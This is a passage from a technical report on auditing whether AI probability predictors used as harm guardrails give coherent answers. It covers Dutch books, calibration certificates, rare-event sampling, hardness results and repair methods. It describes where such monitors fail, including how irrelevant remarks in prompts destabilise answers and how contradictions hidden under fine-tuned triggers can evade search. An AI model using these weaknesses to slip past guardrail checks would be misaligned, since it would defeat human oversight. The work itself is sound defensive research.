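Some residuals come from a model's sensitivity to phrasing, so a single set of answers can mislead. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured the size of this effect. In each test, a model received some records, such as an inspection log, and was asked in separate calls for the probability of an event X, the probability of each possible hidden cause z, and the probability of X given each cause. The residual is the gap in log-odds between the direct answer for P(X) and Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

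Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If the residuals are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1, the contradiction is persistent. If they are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, the answers are unstable but average out to almost nothing. Write r̄ for an item's mean residual over the three wordings and σ² for the variance due to wording. The persistent part is then

persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

or zero if the difference is negative. The subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three.

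GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean absolute residual, 0.26 in log-odds, but GLM's persistent residual was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging over wordings would therefore help GLM much more. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of the seven models, with mean residuals of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than 2 percentage points.

Potash had the correct answer to every question, and large residuals tended to accompany large errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 within each model). In Gemini's worst contradictions, the direct answer was usually further from the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the answer calculated from the other three was worse on average. An auditor who finds that q(H) conflicts with the other three answers therefore can't assume that the calculated answer is more accurate.

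These results provide little evidence about rare harms, because Potash kept the correct probabilities of events and causes between 0.1 and 0.9. The scoring also raised any answer below 0.01 to 0.01. That floor is reasonable for that range, but it would turn both 0.00006 and 0.00051 into 0.01 and hide the contradiction between them. An audit of rare harms needs a much lower floor, well below the harm threshold.

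### Finding the best Dutch book

To test a whole list of answers at once, the auditor can compute its exploitability, as Andrews and Sarkar do. In the earlier notation, the linear program chooses a stake bᵢ on each event and a guaranteed profit t:

maximize t, subject to
Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Each outcome adds one constraint requiring the bets to earn at least t if that outcome happens. Splitting every stake into an amount bought and an amount sold makes the absolute values linear, so standard software can solve the resulting linear program.

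In their stock example, the program had fourteen events to bet on and used three. It buys a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges, at prices of 0.4000 and 0.3833, and sells a third of a unit on the combined range at 0.8167. The payouts always cancel, because the combined range occurs exactly when one of the narrow ones does. The bettor keeps the difference in price:

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0334 / 3 ≈ 0.011.

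The smallest change that makes the answers agree is also 0.011. The two numbers match because a bettor facing any fixed joint distribution does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its probability under that distribution.

Adding events to the list can raise exploitability but never lower it, because any set of bets on the shorter list is still available on the longer one, with zero stakes on the new events. A low value may therefore mean only that the list was short, and comparing two predictors requires using the same list for both. The number of possible outcomes can double with each added event, so the method suits short lists.

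For rare harms, exploitability has the weakness that the plant example showed. Against the guardrail's four answers, a bettor can guarantee only about 0.00018 per unit staked. A small change to the program fixes this. Instead of asking how far the answers must move in probability, ask for the smallest factor f by which they must change. For a trial value of f, every answer q(y | x) contributes the condition

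q(y | x) × P(x) / f ≤ P(x and y) ≤ f × q(y | x) × P(x).

These conditions are linear in the outcome probabilities, so a computer can check whether any joint distribution meets them all, then repeat the check with a smaller or larger f. The list has to include q(x) itself, because otherwise a distribution that gives x probability zero could meet the conditions. It should also include complements, because a small relative change in an answer near 1 can be a large relative change in its complement.

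| Answers | Exploitability | Smallest factor f |
|---|---|---|
| Stock example (three answers) | 0.011 | 1.02 |
| Guardrail example (four answers) | 0.00018 | 2.1 |

The stock example scores about sixty times worse on exploitability than the guardrail example, although changes of 2 percent would make it coherent. In the guardrail example, at least one answer has to change by a factor of two or more.

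### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days, with two stocks for each, and collected 365,100 answers. The four possible ranges for the next day's return combine into fourteen events, excluding "none" and "any". GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with a mean exploitability of 0.0021. Rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005 of that. The guardrail's dangerous contradiction, at 0.00018, is less than a tenth of even this model's average.

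Most of the further experiments used the same model. Questions that linked two stocks or two days raised exploitability, and not only because they made the list longer. With the number of events held fixed, lists with tighter logical links were more exploitable, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Questions about harm usually have such links because they concern chains of events.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of them made the answers significantly less coherent. The remarks that raised exploitability most, in some cases by a factor of ten, included a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this sensitivity, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five passes. An audit should therefore vary the surrounding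 text as well as repeat the question.

When the model answered all fourteen questions in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with Dutch books built from forecasting questions. They checked whether three language models gave probabilities that didn't sum to one, rated a broader event less likely than a narrower one, or gave the same event different probabilities under two descriptions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half the scenarios. Within one dialogue, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. A guardrail that asks one question per session gets the less coherent answers, so an audit conducted in one long conversation would greatly overstate their coherence.

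Measured coherence also depends on how the probability is obtained from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from summing to one. For one open-weight model, the gap was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. A commercial model built to return probabilities had a gap of 0.064.

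The problem persists even with better forecasting. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it about real events. Its probabilities for questions and their complements had a root-mean-square deviation from a sum of one of about 0.22, and its probabilities for sets of three or more alternatives had one of about 0.47.

Few of these tests involve conditional probabilities. Andrews notes that Paleka and colleagues included them in an earlier set of consistency checks and found substantial violations even in models that reason at length.

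### What incoherence can prove about calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 20 percent probability happen 20 percent of the time. Checking this normally requires outcomes, which are scarce for rare harms. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) uses the predictor's answers alone to derive a certificate, which is a lower limit on its calibration error that holds whatever the outcomes were.

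Kato gives a counterexample showing that the average distance from coherence is not such a limit. A predictor answers questions about an event A and its complement, and its answers follow four equally common patterns. The distance column shows half the difference between the sum of the two answers and one, which is the smallest average change that would make them coherent.

| q(A) | q(not A) | Distance from coherence | A possible outcome |
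|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A never happens |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A always happens |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | A never happens |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | A always happens |

The average distance is 3/16. Under the outcomes in the last column, the answers about A are perfectly calibrated. The answers of 0.5 for "not A" are also calibrated, because "not A" is true half the time when the predictor gives that answer, even though these answers contradict the answers about A on every occasion. Only the answers 0.75 and 0.25 are miscalibrated, each by 0.25. They make up a quarter of all the answers, so the average calibration error is 1/16.

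Kato proves that no other outcomes would give a smaller error. The answers therefore prove a calibration error of 1/16, and an auditor who reported the average distance would claim three times too much. (The figure of 3/16 is a valid limit for a stricter standard, which compares frequencies separately for every pair of answers.)

Kato computes a certificate using a bettor who never sees an outcome. Before each new input, the bettor fixes a rule under which the stake on a question may depend only on the answer to that question. Every bet then settles as if the worst possible outcome for the bettor had happened. A calibrated predictor can't lose on average to such a bettor, so a profit too large to be luck proves miscalibration. Kato also requires the stakes to change gradually with the answers, because the exact limit can jump from 0 to above 1/4 when answers of 0.5 shift slightly.

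A preregistered study covered four predictors on two sets of texts. One of the eight combinations failed a pilot criterion, so Kato collected no final data for it. The final certificates for the other seven were all positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. The number of texts needed for a certificate to first become positive ranged from 170 to 1,580.

A positive certificate for a group of questions means that at least one answer in the group has an error at least as large as the certificate. It does not show which answer, so a positive certificate for a group that includes q(H) does not prove that q(H) is wrong. A certificate of zero means only that the answers were not refuted, because coherent but false answers always score zero.

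This method is currently a poor fit for rare harms. It covers only unconditional events, so an auditor would have to replace q(H | R) with q(R and H) and q(R). It also measures error as an absolute difference in probability, so if the stated probabilities and the true frequencies all average below 0.001, the calibration error is at most 0.002. The version with a fixed number of inputs needs about 1.8 million of them to bring the allowance for chance down to 0.002 at 95 percent confidence.

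### Random, stratified and adversarial search

An auditor looking for violations in unlisted contexts can draw queries at random from the expected deployment distribution, draw them within chosen groups (strata), or hunt for bad cases. Stratifying can greatly reduce the number of draws needed if the auditor knows which group to search. Let w be the share of queries that belong to a group, and v the share of the group's queries that exceed the tolerance. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation in the group, random search needs about 3/(w × v) draws, and search within the group needs about 3/v.

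| Group's share of queries (w) | Violations within the group (v) | Random draws | Draws within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 300 million | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 30 billion | 30,000 |

Measuring a violation rate takes far more draws than finding one violation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about a different rare event, the reproduction of training text. Estimating a small rate p to within 10 percent of its value, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 384/p draws, over a hundred times as many as detecting a single violation.

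An auditor who knows each group's share can calculate the overall violation rate by multiplying each group's rate by its share and adding the results. Even without the shares, each group's rate is valid for that group. These separate rates are often enough for safety, since an overall rate would give the backup server almost no weight.

Adversarial search starts from a query and changes its wording or context, keeping the changes that increase the residual. The irrelevant notes in the stock experiments show that even crude changes can work. Any violation the search finds is real, because the predictor did give those answers, but the search does not show how common such violations are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that optimization can find cases too rare to matter in practice, and can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong kind of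 input or getting stuck.

### Estimating how often rare failures occur

Importance sampling lets an auditor use a targeted search to estimate how often violations occur in deployment. The auditor samples suspicious queries more often than they occur in deployment, then reduces their weight to compensate. If queries about R make up one in 1,000 in deployment but half of the audit, each violation among them counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a violation. The estimate is correct on average as long as the audit can draw every query that might violate the tolerance.

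Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with one that needs no examples of the failure. They estimated how often random inputs would make each of three small language models produce a particular word or word fragment as its top choice. The true rates, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs. The same framework fits an audit if the input is an identity and the rare event is a residual above the tolerance.

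Two importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients to find inputs that favoured the target. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, turning tens of thousands of real states into billions of artificial ones, and counted how many of these would produce the target. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

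Importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an example, and for the rarest targets it often finds none and estimates the probability as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this with a method that moves toward the failure in stages. For example, an event with probability one in a million can be split into six stages, where one in ten of the remaining cases passes each stage. The method works on the model's internal states, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them.

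It generally beat activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. An auditor who has to avoid missing a harm may reasonably prefer that bias.

Other methods handle models whose output varies between runs on the same input, which matters if a predictor writes out its reasoning before answering. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a second model that produces harmful outputs more often, then reweights the samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that combines several such sampling distributions. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It periodically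 shifts sampling toward partly written outputs that look likely to end in the rare event.

### When common queries can predict rare ones

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model produces a harmful output, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

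Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time.

An auditor could try the same with residuals, although Jones and colleagues did not. If one identity in 100 has a residual above 0.5 nats and one in 1,000 has one above 0.8, the threshold rises by 0.3 nats for each tenfold drop in frequency. If that trend continues, one in 100,000 will exceed 1.4 nats.

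Such a prediction is reasonable when the rare cases are the extremes of the same distribution that the test sampled. The auditor should check this by predicting the worst residual in a larger sample and then drawing that sample. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, and only with test and deployment queries from the same source.

Extrapolating from other residuals isn't reasonable when the rare queries fail for a reason that doesn't affect the others. If one query in 100,000 mentions the backup server and the predictor has learned something false about backup servers, a test of 1,000 queries will miss that group 99 percent of the time, and the line through the other residuals contains no information about it. Even if the operator knows that the worst residual in 100,000 is probably about 1.4, they don't know which query has it. Querying q(H | R)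 directly is better than any extrapolation.

### When a search finds nothing

If a random search finds no violations, the 3/n rule bounds their total share, and a random search within a group gives the same bound for that group. Neither result shows that a particular untested query is free of violations. An adversarial search that finds no violations gives no numerical bound, because its queries are not drawn from a known distribution.

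Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem using a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random makes it easy to estimate how often a random input would produce it. If a predictor contradicted itself only on inputs with certain codes, every adversarial search would likewise miss the contradictions.

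An auditor can test how well a search finds contradictions by planting some. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the predictor to give inconsistent answers about twenty triggers, and a second team searches for the contradictions without knowing what the triggers are. If the team finds all twenty, its detection rate for contradictions of that kind is at least 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it finds only five, then finding nothing in the real predictor is weak evidence that the predictor is coherent. The result applies only to contradictions like the planted ones, and fine-tuning may produce cruder faults than ordinary training.

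Even a perfect search for contradictions would miss answers that are coherent but wrong. Finding those errors would require data about scripts that had reached a backup server.

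## Why coherence cannot be checked exhaustively

An audit covers only the questions that somebody listed, so it cannot rule out contradictions elsewhere. A computer can test any short list of answers for coherence, but there are far too many small groups of queries to test them all. Even if every small group passed, the answers together might still fit no joint distribution.

### Contradictions that no small group contains

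*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives an example of the same form as the plant predictor's three answers, with q(B) = 0.5, q(A | B) = 0.5 and q(A) = 0.1. Any two of these values fit some joint distribution, but no joint distribution fits all three. An auditor who compared answers two at a time would therefore miss the inconsistency.

Contradictions can be hidden in larger groups in the same way. For example, five alarms might each sound with probability 0.5, while a predictor gives probability 2/3, for each pair, that exactly one of the two sounds.

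| Alarms considered together | Pairs | Most pairs that can disagree at once | Highest possible average probability of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

The predictor's answers about any four of the alarms fit a joint distribution in which exactly two of the four sound every time, with each choice of two equally likely. Each pair then disagrees, meaning that only one of the two sounds, with probability 2/3. But the most even split of five alarms is three against two, so at most six of the ten pairs can disagree at once, and the average probability of disagreement cannot exceed 0.6. The predictor's answers about all five alarms are therefore incoherent, even though checking every group of four would find no error.

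The same construction works at any size. With 21 alarms and a disagreement probability of 10/19, every group of 20 fits a joint distribution, but the full set does not. The limit for 21 alarms is 11/21, which is 0.0025 lower, so an auditor would also need a tight tolerance to detect the incoherence.

### Probabilistic satisfiability

In computer science, testing a whole list of probabilities for coherence is called probabilistic satisfiability. The input is a list of m statements, each with a probability, built from n yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not". The test determines whether any joint distribution gives every statement its stated probability. It can include a conditional answer q(A | B) = d as the linear equation P(A and B) = d × P(B). *Consistency Checking and Querying in Probabilistic Databases under Integrity Constraints* (2013) studies a similar problem for databases,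 where each record has a probability and the records must obey rules (for instance, that no patient occupies two beds).

This problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. It includes the ordinary satisfiability problem of logic as a special case, because when every stated probability is 1, a joint distribution exists exactly when all the statements can be true together. Probabilistic satisfiability stays NP-complete even if each statement involves only two variables, as with the alarms.

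Solutions are quick to check, even though a joint distribution over 100 binary variables covers about 1.3 × 10³⁰ outcomes. A set of m answers imposes only m + 1 linear equations, including the one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If these equations have a solution without negative numbers, they have one in which at most m + 1 outcomes have probabilities above zero. A developer could therefore prove that 200 answers about 100 variables are coherent by listing at most 201 outcomes and their probabilities, which a laptop could verify at once, but finding the right outcomes is hard.

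One could instead write down every inequality that coherent answers must satisfy, but the number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of statements. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the coherent answers to a list of questions as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and characterizes those faces. Each face corresponds to one inequality, such as the limit of six disagreeing pairs among five alarms. Pairwise disagreement probabilities must satisfy 4 inequalities for three statements, 56 for five, 116,764 for seven, and more than 217 million for eight.

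### Checks limited to k statements

A cheaper option is to fix a number k and test every group of k statements, using all the answers that mention only those statements. Each group has at most 2ᵏ outcomes, and the number of groups grows no faster than nᵏ. For a fixed k the total cost is thus polynomial in n, although it rises steeply with k. For 100 statements:

| k | Groups | Outcomes per group |
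|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 |
| 5 | 75 million | 32 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

These tests form a hierarchy. Answers that pass at one level also pass at every lower level, and the highest level is the exact test. The alarms show that no lower level is enough in general to guarantee coherence.

By asking more questions, an auditor can sometimes detect a large contradiction while checking only a few variables at a time. For example, suppose twelve pressure gauges along a pipe each read high half the time. The predictor gives neighbouring gauges a 0.02 probability of disagreeing, but gives the first and last a probability of 0.5, as though they were unrelated. Coherence limits that last number to 11 × 0.02 = 0.22. Yet the predictor's answers about any eleven of the gauges fit a joint distribution, because leaving one out removes a link in the chain between the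 ends. If the auditor also asks how often the first gauge disagrees with each of the third through the eleventh, at least one group of three gauges must exceed its coherence limit by 0.028 or more, whatever the nine new answers are. This does not help with the alarms, where the predictor has already answered for every pair.

### A contradiction in four values

A neural network implicitly answers far more queries than anyone could list. In *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, Emerson (2026) considers two circuits, one that computes q(x | y) and another that computes q(y | x), and asks whether a single joint distribution yields both. Here x and y are long descriptions, such as the states of 100 components and the readings of 100 sensors, and the circuits are general enough to simulate common kinds of neural network.

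If every probability is above zero, two incompatible circuits always have a short certificate of incompatibility. It consists of four values, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, for which

q(x₁ | y₁) q(y₁ | x₂) q(x₂ | y₂) q(y₂ | x₁) ≠ q(y₁ | x₁) q(x₁ | y₂) q(y₂ | x₂) q(x₂ | y₁).

The smallest case has two values on each side. Let x be the state of the relief valve (V if stuck) and y the state of the tank (L if leaking), and let the predictor answer:

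- q(L | V) = 0.8 and q(L | not V) = 0.2
- q(V | L) = 0.5 and q(V | not L) = 0.5

In the first two answers, a stuck valve raises the odds of a leak from 0.25 to 4, an odds ratio of 16. In the other two, a leak leaves the odds of a stuck valve unchanged, an odds ratio of 1. A joint distribution has the same odds ratio in both directions, so no joint distribution fits all four answers. The two sides of the formula are 0.01 and 0.16. Any three of the answers are compatible, but given the first three, q(V | not L) would have to be about 0.059.

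This test suits rare conditions because the probabilities of V and L cancel out of it. In the guardrail example, q(H | R) = 0.5 and q(H | not R) = 0.00001 give an odds ratio of about 100,000. If the predictor also answered q(R | H) = 0.5 and q(R | not H) = 0.0005, the reverse direction would give about 2,000. The two ratios should be equal but would differ by a factor of 50, even though the trigger R occurs in only one case in a thousand.

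Emerson also proves the converse, that a joint distribution exists if no four values violate the formula. The proof builds the joint from ratios to one reference pair. The same construction shows that if the two sides always agree to within 10 percent, some joint distribution matches every q(x | y) exactly and every q(y | x) to within 10 percent. This bounds the error on each individual query, which an average residual cannot do.

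This is consistent with the alarm example, in which small tests were not enough, because each value of x here is a complete description of 100 components. Each test therefore involves few values, but about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ tests remain even with the reference pair fixed. A predictor that also answers questions about *parts* of x and y can contradict itself in further ways.

### Checking a certificate and finding one

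Checking a certificate of incompatibility takes eight queries and some multiplication, so anyone can verify a published one without trusting its finder. Finding one is harder. Emerson proves that deciding compatibility is co-NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

The proof uses a logical formula with n variables to construct two circuits. The first gives every x the same probability, whatever y is. The second gives every y the same probability when x makes the formula true, but doubles the weight on y = x when x makes the formula false. The circuits are compatible exactly when the formula is true for every x, so a fast test for compatibility would also be a fast test for whether a formula can be false.

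Suppose n is 20 and exactly one x makes the formula false. Four values chosen at random then have about a 4 in 2⁴⁰ chance of being a certificate, so an auditor would need roughly 275 billion random draws to find one. The average squared log residual would be about 2 × 10⁻¹², even though some answers contradict others by a factor of two. Trying every x is still feasible with 20 variables, but not with 100.

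A short proof can establish coherence for a short list of complicated statements, but for a network with exponentially many answers, short proofs can establish only incoherence. An auditor may therefore be able to prove that a network is incoherent, but failing to find such a proof does not show that the network is coherent.

These are worst-case results. Networks are not trained to hide a formula, and searching where contradictions are likely may work well. But the theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can check every network for contradictions, so concluding that a particular network has none requires a reason specific to that network.

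### When some probabilities are zero

Four-value tests are no longer enough if the predictor may answer 0. Emerson takes an example from Arnold and Gokhale that one can picture as three machines and three alarms. Machine 1 sets off alarm A or B with equal probability, machine 2 sets off B or C, and machine 3 sets off C or A. The predictor also answers the reverse question:

- alarm B comes from machine 1 twice as often as from machine 2
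- alarm C comes from machine 2 twice as often as from machine 3
- alarm A comes from machine 3 twice as often as from machine 1

Machine 1 must then be active twice as often as machine 2, which is active twice as often as machine 3, which is active twice as often as machine 1. Every four-value test passes because both sides of the formula are zero, and the contradiction appears only when all three comparisons are combined.

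In a large network such loops can be exponentially long, and Emerson proves that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists believe some of these are much harder than those in NP. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues avoid this case by requiring every answer to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the predictor gives even one of the missing combinations (say, machine 1 and alarm C) a positive probability in both directions, two four-value tests together cover the loop. Their errors must multiply to 8, so at least one test fails by a factor of about 2.8 or more. But that test depends on the ratio between two answers that may both be tiny, so rounding small probabilities to zero could erase the evidence.

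### Limits on the number of questions

A faster computer would not reduce the number of questions an auditor has to ask. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, January 2026 version) shows that verifying the consistency of a whole collection of claims can take exponentially many oracle queries in the worst case. The oracle is a language model that reads a set of claims and answers only "consistent" or "inconsistent". The claims are in ordinary language and are true or false, with no probabilities attached.

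Suppose there are 40 claims, the oracle can check at most 20 at a time, and the only conflict appears when one particular set of 20 is checked together. A query about any other set of 20 returns "consistent" and rules out only that set. In the worst case, the auditor needs about 138 billion queries, one for each possible set of 20, however fast the computer is.

He and colleagues also describe conflicts that involve every claim. For instance, 24 hourly log entries might each record whether a switch changed position, while a final note records that the switch ended the day where it began. If the entries record an odd number of changes, the entries and the note cannot all be right, but any 24 of these 25 claims can be.

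The practical method, QXR, finds a conflict with an older divide-and-conquer algorithm, QuickXplain, which splits an inconsistent set of claims in half and queries each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both are consistent, the conflict must include claims from each, so the algorithm shrinks the second half while holding the first fixed, then shrinks the first while holding what remains of the second fixed. With a perfect oracle, finding a conflict of k claims among n takes a number of queries proportional to k × log n. For three claims among 64, that is a small multiple of 18, while checking every group of three would take 41,664 queries.

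Divide and conquer saves work only if the first question, whether all 64 claims are consistent, is answered reliably. He and colleagues warn that a language model's judgments may get worse as the number of claims grows. For probabilities, a linear program can answer the question exactly when the list is short, but for a long list this is again the hard problem of probabilistic satisfiability. Divide and conquer is therefore a good way to locate a contradiction in an inconsistent list, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to show that a list is consistent.

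### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness arguments rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard form of logical satisfiability, takes exponential time to solve.

The results above do not depend on this hypothesis. NP-completeness and Emerson's theorems come from translating one problem into another, and they still rule out polynomial-time methods unless P = NP, which remains an open question. An algorithm can also be faster than exponential and still be much too slow to use. The limits on oracle queries also hold, because they concern the number of queries rather than the number of computing steps.

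### Proofs from an untrusted prover

*How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) examines whether an auditor can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's many conditional answers are self-consistent. An auditor cannot do this alone for every network unless P = NP, but may be able to by questioning a more powerful party, even one that might lie.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power puts a series of questions to a prover. Lecture slides from MIT give the two main requirements. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The slides also give a theorem from around 1990 that every claim a computer can decide with polynomial memory has an efficient verifier of this kind. Emerson shows that compatibility is such a claim. So a developer with enough computing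 power could, in principle, convince an auditor that two circuits are compatible, even though the auditor could never run all the tests.

The sum-check protocol shows how a verifier can confirm a huge sum without adding it up. Take the joint distribution from the start of the report, in thousandths: 6 for a stuck valve and a leak, 14 for a stuck valve alone, 4 for a leak alone, and 976 for neither. The prover claims that the total is 1,000. Both parties know the formula

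f(v, l) = 976(1 − v)(1 − l) + 14v(1 − l) + 4(1 − v)l + 6vl,

which gives the four table entries when v and l are 0 or 1 but accepts other numbers too.

1. The prover adds up the two values of l and sends the result as a function of v, which is 980 − 960v. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, 980 and 20, add up to 1,000.
2. The verifier picks a random number for v, say 7, where the function equals −5,740.
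3. The prover sends f(7, l) as a function of l. Its values at 0 and 1 are −5,758 and 18, which add up to −5,740 as they should.
4. The verifier picks a random l, say 3, where this function equals 11,570, then calculates f(7, 3) directly and gets the same number.

A prover who claimed a total of 1,010 would have to send a false function in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random v the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value. The prover then has to defend another false number in the next step, and the verifier detects the falsehood at the end through its own calculation.

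With two variables, this saves no work. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses the protocol to test language-model agents as provers, on sums with at least 2²⁸⁸ terms. The verifier needs only one short exchange per variable and one evaluation at the end. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, and a false claim survives any one round with probability at most 5/(2⁶¹ − 1). Over 288 rounds, these probabilities add up to less than one in a quadrillion.

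To apply the protocol to coherence, the prover would claim that the number of four-value violations, also a sum over an enormous number of cases, is zero. Since no trained network is exactly coherent, the count would have to include only violations beyond a stated tolerance. The verifier would need the network's weights, because the protocol works on a formula for the computation rather than on sampled answers. For a network with billions of operations, that formula is huge. The prover's task is harder still, because producing a convincing proof may take exponential time, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists whenever the claim is true.

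## Replacing or repairing incoherent answers

An engineer who cannot show that a predictor is coherent can change how its answers are produced. Some methods derive every answer from a single joint distribution. Others keep the predictor and repair its answers, replace them with ranges, or spend more computation on each question. None relies on a penalty's effect extending to unsampled queries, but all have drawbacks, and a coherent answer can still be wrong.

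| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict statements in one fixed order and sum for everything else | Exact answers are coherent | Sums can be too long to compute | Sampling error and errors in the model |
| Use a probabilistic circuit | Answers are coherent and quick to compute | Poorer fit to complex data | Errors in the model |
| Fit one joint distribution to the predictor's answers | Repaired answers are coherent | Many queries, and a choice of which ones matter most | The predictor's errors, plus new ones from the fit |
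| Compute a range from trusted answers | The true probability is in the range if the trusted answers are right | Ranges can be wide, and long lists are hard | Errors in the trusted answers |
| Average over proposed explanations | None | Many calls per question | Contradictions among intermediate answers |

### Predicting in a fixed order

An autoregressive model of n yes-or-no statements outputs the probability of each statement given the ones before it. Multiplying these outputs gives the probability of any complete combination. The 2ⁿ products always sum to 1, whatever the network's weights, so the model defines a joint distribution without any consistency penalty. Every other conditional is a ratio of two sums:

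P(H | R) = (total over combinations with R and H) / (total over combinations with R).

With 20 statements, the upper sum has 262,144 terms, which is easy. With 100 statements it has about 3 × 10²⁹. (Marginalization models train a second network to avoid such sums, which is why they need a penalty.)

There is no general shortcut for computing a model's probabilities exactly. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes a model that writes m random bits, stops at once if they satisfy a given logical formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. Each step is easy to compute, but the probability that the model stops right after the m bits is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it exactly means counting the solutions. This makes the problem #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions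 that are quick to check.

A model can easily condition on the start of a sequence, because it only has to continue from there. A designer can therefore put known triggers first. This does not help with triggers that nobody listed, or with questions about an earlier event given a later one, such as the probability that a script reached the backup server given that data was lost.

For those questions, engineers usually estimate the sums by sampling complete cases from the model, and the error is largest when the condition is rare. Suppose R has probability 10⁻⁶ and comes late in the order. Estimating P(H | R) = h to within a margin m, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 1.96² × h(1 − h) / m² cases in which R is true, and each such case takes a million draws on average.

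| Aim | Cases with R | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| See R at least once | 1 | 3 million |
| Estimate P(H given R) = 0.5 to within 0.1 | 96 | 96 million |
| Estimate P(R) to within 10 percent of its value | 384 | 384 million |
| Estimate P(H given R) = 0.001 to within 10 percent of its value | 384,000 | 384 billion |

If R came first in the order, 96 draws would be enough for the second row.

Better sampling methods reduce these numbers. In *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024), importance sampling cut the variance about sixfold for the same amount of computation. A similar gain here would reduce 96 million draws to 16 million. Splitting the event into stages, as Parulekar and Liu do, can reduce them far more. With six stages of probability one in ten and independent draws at each, estimating P(R) to within 10 percent takes about 21,000 draws per stage,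 or about 124,000 in total instead of 384 million. However, this requires finding a score that measures progress towards R.

Beam search keeps only the most probable sequences it finds, so it gives a lower bound on an event's probability. A lower bound on the probability of harm can justify blocking an action but not allowing it. To justify allowing an action, the search would have to find harmless sequences that together cover almost all of the probability, such as 99.99 percent for a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

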